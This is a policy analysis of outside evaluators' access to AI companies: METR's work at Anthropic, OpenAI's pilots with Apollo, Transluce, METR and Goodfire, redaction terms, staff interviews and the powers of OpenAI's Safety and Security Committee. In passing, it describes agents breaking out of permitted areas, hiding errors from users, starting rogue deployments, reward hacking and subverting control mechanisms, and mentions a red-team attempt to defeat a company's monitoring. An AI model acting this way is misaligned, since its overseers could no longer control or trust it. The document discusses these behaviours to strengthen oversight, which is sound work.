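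Training records show what behaviour the company rewarded, which faults it tried to correct and how successive versions changed. An assessor needs to know what the training rewarded to answer one of the questions in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which is whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misbehaviour. Companies sometimes agree to share these records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms from November 2026 under which Apollo Research is to see selected training data, intermediate versions and records of interventions in training.

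Incident records cover what a model did in real work, rather than in a test it might have recognised. They can reveal that an agent broke out of its permitted area or hid an error from its user. But they contain only what the company's monitoring caught. An expert therefore also needs to know how much activity the company monitored, and how well, to judge whether a month without recorded incidents reflects good behaviour or poor monitoring.

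Staff often know things that nobody wrote down, such as that a test was rushed or that a manager dropped a concern. They can also be wrong, or see only their own part of the work, so an expert should check their accounts against the records. Interviews must be private, because an employee may not criticise a launch in front of the person planning it. The choice of interviewees matters for the same reason as the choice of tests. Under the November terms, OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

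An expert with incident records but no use of the model may learn more about how it behaves as an agent than one who has queried it for a month, so these kinds of access can't be strictly ranked. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and then combines them into three levels. The lowest offers queries and minimal information, and the highest offers full access to the internals and comprehensive information. The paper suggests the highest level for models with a sudden jump in capability, or where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. An outside expert panel would often qualify under the second criterion.

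### Time, staff support and notice

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically get access for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. OpenAI told a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, that the longest any outside evaluator had continuous access to its o3 model before release was more than two weeks. Evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, but the number was still capped.

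With more time, evaluators can repair a broken test and run it again, which may uncover an ability they had missed or show that an alarming result was a fluke.

The review of the attack on Hugging Face shows how a short visit limits what experts can examine themselves. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers were first given two days on OpenAI's premises, then invited back for a total of six. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

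A part-time panel could probably read only a sample of a company's records, and a sample can miss rare problems. Suppose a company has records of 50,000 sessions in which AI agents worked on its systems, and an expert needs two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks, while a random sample of 300 would take ten hours. If 1% of the sessions contain a serious problem, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only five of the 50,000 do, the chance is about 3%.

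Ten hours is therefore enough to find a common fault if the panel chooses the sample, but reading three hundred sessions picked by the company would not give the same assurance. Finding rare faults takes search tools and people who know how to use them, so a panel of busy specialists needs analysts who report to it. The panel also needs help from the company's engineers. For example, training a model further for a test requires settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and Casper and colleagues point out that reusing these settings is much quicker than working them out again.

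Experts need enough notice of a launch for their work to affect the decision. Charnock and colleagues put the longest evaluations at more than 20 business days, or four weeks. A panel that needs four weeks but hears of a launch two weeks ahead must either skip half its work or ask for a delay when customers and partners already expect the product. If the panel starts early, the company may change the model after the experts have tested it. OpenAI dealt with this for o3 by giving assessors both early versions and the final candidates. A panel could do its slow work on an early version and keep some time to check what had changed.

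### METR's Frontier Risk Report as a review process

The risk may also arise before any release, when a company's own staff use a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, therefore examined how companies use AI agents internally and was not tied to a product launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

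Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The public report appeared about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. That would be too slow for many release decisions but is workable for a review that a company repeats once or twice a year.

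METR drew on most of the kinds of access described above. *Progress Report* (2026) lists incidents that companies had reported privately to METR, information about the design of their models, and METR's own tests and open-ended challenges. A METR researcher also spent some weeks inside Anthropic, in a project that an Anthropic employee had started separately, and tried to defeat the company's monitoring by acting as a misbehaving model would. Reading a description of the monitoring would not have shown how well it withstood an attack.

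Broadly, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop. It wrote that its broad access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Greater access can thus support a reassuring conclusion, which gives a company with a sound case a reason to grant that access.

METR relied in part on the companies' own statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. To confirm such statements, experts need training records or private conversations with the people who ran the training, because using the model is not enough.

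METR acknowledged that a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, even after reading its private report. All four companies named in the published report stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out. This arrangement is worse than the one in the persuasion example, which requires the company to report the result whatever it is.

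Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR disclosed this only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided comparing companies. METR said its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices, but it stood by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. A second exercise ran from August to October 2026.

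### Trade secrets, security and legal privilege

Companies have real reasons for limiting what outsiders see. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that some safety information could help people misuse its models, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic responded by showing more to a few outsiders in private, an arrangement it compared to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The difficulty is that the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, a person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

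The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish such facts, but a weaker reason to withhold them from eight people under a duty of confidence, and its strength depends on the kind of access they would have. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with detailed output probabilities could work out parts of a model's design, and that one who studies the filters could learn how to get round them. They add that someone who reviews several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

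On-site reading deals with much of this. An expert can study training records on the company's computer, in a room that no files leave, with a log of everything opened. For the model, Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could also build their tests on a mock version and send them to the company to run on the real one. The paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. The comparison has limits because treaties back those inspectors, but it shows that outsiders can routinely inspect highly sensitive places.

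It is harder to stop experts from passing on what they have read and remembered. Companies already run this risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire, and Casper and colleagues argue that know-how may be more likely to leak through employees than through auditors. They concede that a company may find it harder to enforce a promise of secrecy against an outside auditor than against an employee. Rules against working for a competitor would help, and would also reduce conflicts of interest.

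Outside organisations can develop their own safeguards for confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks, approved devices and training in which colleagues practise deflecting awkward questions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only those working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. A panel of eight professors at eight universities has no such safeguards, so its members would do better to work on company equipment. This takes up company staff time, but assigning one employee to the panel could limit the amount.

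Screening the experts is reasonable when they will see how a model could help make a weapon. But if the company does the screening and does not have to explain a refusal, it gets a second chance to remove people who might object. A government office or a contractor could do the checks instead, using criteria the company set before it knew the candidates' names.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows such a communication to an outsider generally risks losing the protection, so it has good reason to withhold it from a panel. The privilege generally does not cover the underlying facts, so the panel can read the system logs and speak to the engineers without seeing a lawyer's opinion on who is liable for an incident. But a company could have its lawyers run the whole investigation and then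 treat everything in it as privileged. A list of the withheld documents, with the date, author and general subject of each, would let the panel check for this.

Narrow exclusions work best when the company defines them before the review and tells the panel each time it uses one. Anthropic, for example, withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture from METR, according to CNA. A panel can usually do without customers' names, but withholding architecture limits a review more. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR's confidence that companies could monitor their most capable models rested partly on information that the models' design kept them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A company could let one screened expert check that property on site and tell the panel whether it holds, while still protecting the rest of the design.

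## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this as a first step towards slowing AI development. The same day Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He made the promise after details of the July attack on Hugging Face had emerged, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

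By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced terms for giving outside evaluators access. An expert panel would need much the same access, and the terms show what a company will grant after a public promise and what it will withhold.

Altman's phrase, taken literally, sets a demanding standard. Employees can use the company's tools and documents, but they can also pursue questions nobody assigned them, by searching old messages or asking a colleague on another team. Anthropic has gone some way towards giving METR both that access and that freedom. OpenAI has mostly granted access to tools and documents, for tasks agreed in advance.

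### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access. CNA reported that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company encourages this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

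Only this small team has access, under enforceable agreements. Infobae reported that METR's other staff are cut off from the work, even those who collaborate on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but presumably also stops the six from asking METR colleagues for help with what they have seen.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered. Anthropic therefore has a reason not to abuse this power, since a public complaint from METR would embarrass it, but readers could not check METR's judgment against the redacted material.

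The list of redaction categories may be longer than press reports suggest. UA.News and CNA give three examples, but Infobae lists the same three as information that employees may not share with METR, so METR could hardly publish it anyway. Anthropic also calls its computing and training information commercially sensitive. If the categories include such information, they cover much of the evidence on how fast and how safely the company builds its models.

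METR is the only organisation in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

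SecureBio has reviewed an Anthropic Risk Report, a document in which the company sets out the dangers of its models and its case for accepting them. *Review of the CB risk determination*, by writers on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic's judgement on the chemical and biological risks of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of non-public evidence on these risks. It argues that an assessor could draw public conclusions about them if Anthropic supplied all the non-public data behind its judgement and answered follow-up questions, and it cites SecureBio's report for an account of this kind of review.

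A published review from the lowest tier is hard to interpret because Anthropic approves what is published, and readers cannot tell whether it blocked anything else. Infobae reports that Anthropic itself lists four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's terms do not meet the last condition.

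Security specialists disagreed about the METR arrangement. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought that six people could not audit a frontier AI company. He argued that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports, and would inevitably leave things unread. He also argued that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision weakened its case, because supervision of large banks involves teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

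Krell is probably right. Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that a bank cannot make its examiners leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

### What METR asked for

METR had published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. In it, METR says it wants the right to disclose that a company has redacted something, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This would not let METR publish the evidence, but readers would know when they are relying on METR's judgement alone.

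METR also set out a method for assessing the worst plausible behaviour of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools. Evaluators can use the simulation tools to put the model into new situations that resemble the company's own.

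According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Reuters reported in October that the companies entered the negotiations worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Researchers and evaluators feared that companies would use publication limits and control over access to influence the results. Anthropic's terms address both concerns. A small, separate team makes leaks less likely, and the right to dispute redactions makes undue influence easier to notice.

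### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published a large study of Anthropic three weeks later, but it does not test the October terms. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it reserved in October.

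According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team examined performance data for the company's released and unreleased models, the computing power used to train its models, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance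 accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, that is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

These figures depend heavily on the method. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. In informal self-reports, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that was even roughly right, most of the gain did not show up in how fast the models improved.

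Access to unreleased models changed the result. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. This is mildly reassuring about the team's independence, because when evaluators find what they expected, it is harder to tell whether they were looking for it.

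Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

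McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, although it also suits Anthropic commercially. It does not rule out showing the details to a few more people in confidence. An outside expert panel could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether it agreed with METR.

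METR's second publication that day shows more directly what access to private documents can add. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

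Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to a figure with consequences under the company's own rules. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It would have been hard to reach the second conclusion from the public report alone.

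### Four separate tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation on a small scale in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents, CNA reported. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

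On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and gave each a separate task. METR will carry out one assessment of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI described METR's terms only as "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

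Apollo Research described its assignment much more fully in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

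Apollo is to receive training data, intermediate versions of models, relevant code, and the available reasoning and rewards from training runs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has limited this access to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

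These limits affect some of the four claims more than others. Apollo can use a well-chosen set of rewards and reasoning to learn a good deal about whether training rewarded subversion. The claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to support, because a single incident outside the agreed models or dates would disprove it. If Apollo finds no attempts, readers will need to know what share of the company's internal use Apollo examined.

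Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. It pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The pilot falls short of Apollo's standard, and Apollo called it a first step towards broader rights.

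Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which are the most candid of the four. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

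Transluce has editorial control over its public report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because a company's staff often use a powerful model for some time before the public does. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception only in an unreleased model, the public report will have to omit the finding. The complete report will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

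Goodfire will send researchers who specialise in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. They will use the company's platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but OpenAI described its own researchers as the work's "primary audience". The arrangement sounds more like technical help than assessment. If Goodfire repairs a fault in a model, someone else should judge whether the repair worked.

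The table compares the terms as the companies, the evaluators and the press have described them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Unclear | Interpretability researchers; number unclear |
| Systems | Tools comparable to those of the company's risk teams | Selected models, code, data and training records | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Largest reinforcement learning run, with "agreed access" | Internal models and training runs |
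| Staff contact | Employees may talk as they would to a colleague | Employees on an approved list; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication | No company approval needed | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction |
| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories; METR may dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions | Confidential information | Confidential information |
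| Pay | None | Unclear; Apollo generally charges the market rate | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | None | Unclear |

### The argument over "employee-like"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of the four had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

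Slack messages can show assessors what formal reports leave out, because staff write them for one another. A report may say that a model passed a test, while messages from that week show that two engineers thought the test was broken. Slack also contains gossip, personal matters and trade secrets, so a company has good reason to hesitate before giving assessors access to all of it. It could instead let them search the channels of the teams whose work they are reviewing, and log the searches.

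Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that Altman's September phrase had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access rather than a contract for a specific job. Apollo's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic, but given this distinction, size alone does not show whether the auditing works. An auditor with a fixed list of claims to check may come close to a serious problem and have no right to look at it.

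OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

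The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but readers can check his point against the published terms. Thezvi largely agrees but welcomes the programme as valuable work by credible organisations.

The work may still be useful. Ahmad's defence is reasonable for a question OpenAI and an assessor can define in advance, such as whether the company's tests detect reward hacking, but less convincing for problems nobody has thought of yet. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Von Arx belongs to the same group, so this forecast does not independently support her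 criticism. Apollo's reports will be better evidence, particularly if they list the questions it could not answer.

### The dismissals and what employees can tell evaluators

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October, about three weeks after Altman's promise. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and called this a significant breach of trust. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also been involved in the investigation.

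In the open letter they sent the following week, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs authorized. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, but that the company was still developing them during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

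Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The letter states that the department failed to do so, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message because her inbox mixed the executive's mail with her own. She told the executive within minutes. The three also mentioned rumours about a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

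The two accounts agree that Wang opened a sensitive email and that the other two communicated extensively with people outside the company. They differ mainly on whether the three had permission and acted in good faith. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may hold evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more confidential information, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well.

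The dismissals can affect evaluators' work whoever is right. Employees considering speaking to METR or Apollo know that METR's previous contact lost his job, and that he believed he was following the rules. Cautious employees would say less, even where the company permits the conversation. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would help in either case, because clear limits would protect both confidential information and honest employees.

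An approved list is clear, but it makes it hard for an employee to start a conversation. If someone not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee therefore cannot use this route to report a concern in confidence.

A made-up example shows how much staff access to evaluators may matter. Suppose 500 people work on a company's models, and five of them know that a team abandoned a worrying test. If the company approves 20 people for interviews without regard to who knows what, the list has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the five. If all 500 may approach the evaluators, and each of the five has a one-in-five chance of doing so, the evaluators have a 67% chance of hearing about the test. If a recent dismissal makes each of the five half as likely to approach them, that chance falls to 41%.

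The example assumes that the five decide independently, but fear may keep them all quiet. Sensible selection would include more people who know the subject, which would raise the 19%, but the company can lower it by leaving out likely critics.

Another restriction is that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some confirmation is reasonable, since a published error could do real harm. But the rule allows OpenAI to refuse to confirm a true statement for which no document exists. Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish the statement itself. Interviews are therefore most useful to Apollo for learning which records to request, and OpenAI may withhold some of those records.

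Easier contact with employees helped METR in its study of Anthropic, where its evidence on productivity came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. The figures were rough, but they helped METR compare employees' experience with the benchmark scores.

### Findings without a seat in the decision

As the companies and evaluators have described them, neither programme gives outsiders a role in release decisions. Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a finding that it is dangerous. Apollo will report on its four claims about subversion, but OpenAI's leaders will decide how much doubt about those claims to accept, and will weigh that doubt against other risks and the benefits of a launch.

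Findings can also be published after the decisions they bear on. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, according to dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. METR may have told the company its view privately before the review appeared. McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own safety policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. It is unclear whether METR's findings prompted those steps or the company had planned them anyway.

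Transluce has the clearest documented route to people with power over a release. It can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay a release. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. But its terms do not require OpenAI to postpone a launch until Transluce's report is ready, or require the committee to reply.

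Before launch, a company could ask a panel whether the evidence from METR, Apollo and its own staff justifies releasing a particular model with particular safeguards. Few evaluators have the range of expertise to answer that question, and OpenAI's terms give each of its four evaluators only part of the evidence. The SSC will receive Transluce's full report, including results the public cannot see, and could show it to a panel before deciding whether to delay a model.

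## Powers: advice, a required answer, delay and veto

Suppose the SSC showed Transluce's full report to an outside panel, and the panel concluded that the model was unsafe. Depending on its powers, the panel might only be able to state its view, or it might be able to stop the release.

### Five powers and who can hold them

From weakest to strongest, a panel could have the right to be consulted, to receive a reasoned answer, to delay a release, to veto it, or to appoint and remove the people who decide. Who can lawfully hold each power depends on where the company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law leaves a company's affairs to its directors unless its charter, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise. The table summarizes the legal position.

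| Power | What the company must do | Who can hold it | How the company could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Ask for advice before it decides | A director, contractor or trustee | Stop asking, or let the contract end |
| Reasoned answer | Follow the advice or explain why not | A director, contractor or trustee, under a contract or policy | Change the policy, or let the contract end |
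| Delay | Wait for a fixed time or until it meets a condition | A committee of directors; a contractor, if the contract is specific | Change the committee's mandate, end the contract, or wait |
| Veto | Drop or change the plan | A committee of directors; a shareholder or outsider, if the charter or a valid contract allows it | Change the committee's mandate, or amend the charter or contract |
| Appointment and removal | Accept the holder's choice of directors | Shareholders, including a trustee who holds special shares | Change the rights of those shares, with any consent the charter requires |

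Consultation demands little of a company, which can ask late, ask a narrow question or ignore the reply. A duty to comply or explain makes advice harder to ignore, because someone has to write down a reason that a director or a court may later read. The duty works best if the answer has a deadline and comes from whoever made the decision. Without such conditions, a company could answer every warning with one sentence saying it had weighed all the evidence.

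Delay and veto overlap. If a panel can delay a launch for only thirty days, management can go ahead after that. But if the panel can delay the launch until the company has dealt with the panel's concerns, and the panel decides when that has happened, it effectively has a veto. A panel that can only halt a launch must act in time to stop it, whereas a launch that needs the panel's approval cannot go ahead until the panel gives it.

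An outside panel may find it hard to enforce a veto that rests on a contract. Delaware's courts have questioned contracts that take central decisions away from directors. A 2024 statute allows many such contracts, but only with current or prospective shareholders, so a panel of non-shareholders would be safer with a veto written into the company's charter. Even under a valid contract, a panel member who sued after a model's release would struggle to show a financial loss. A court order would also come too late if the company had already published the model's weights.

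The power to remove people can also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because, according to Quartz, it thought he "was not consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but he returned within days, after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. An outside panel is unlikely to have more leverage over a chief executive than a board does.

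### How the SSC gained the power to halt a release

At first, the SSC could only make recommendations. In September 2024, OpenAI adopted the SSC's proposals for the committee's own future. Under *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee of the board with four members: Zico Kolter as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. It would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

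This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch by itself. Altman was still a director, so he would have had a vote if the full board had to agree. OpenAI (2025) omitted the phrase in a February update on its voluntary commitments and described the authority as the SSC's own.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee firmer backing in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Each attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

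The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. The nonprofit and the corporation must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The corporation's directors and the SSC's members may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding such matters, not shareholders' financial interests.

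Kolter cannot join the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists matching commitments.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The California text also describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice. The main change was that OpenAI now owed these commitments to two states. In California, either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

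Outside reactions were cautious but fairly positive. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). He also found it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

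Of the five powers, the SSC has a veto over management, but its power over the nonprofit's board is much weaker because the board created the committee and can presumably change its mandate. Under the California agreement, the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but OpenAI must also give the state advance notice of any material change to that authority. OpenAI could argue that notice is enough, and California could reply that reducing the committee's power would breach the agreement. The text does not settle this or specify how much notice OpenAI must give, although it sets a minimum of 21 days for some other changes, such as a new owner for the corporation or a new mission.

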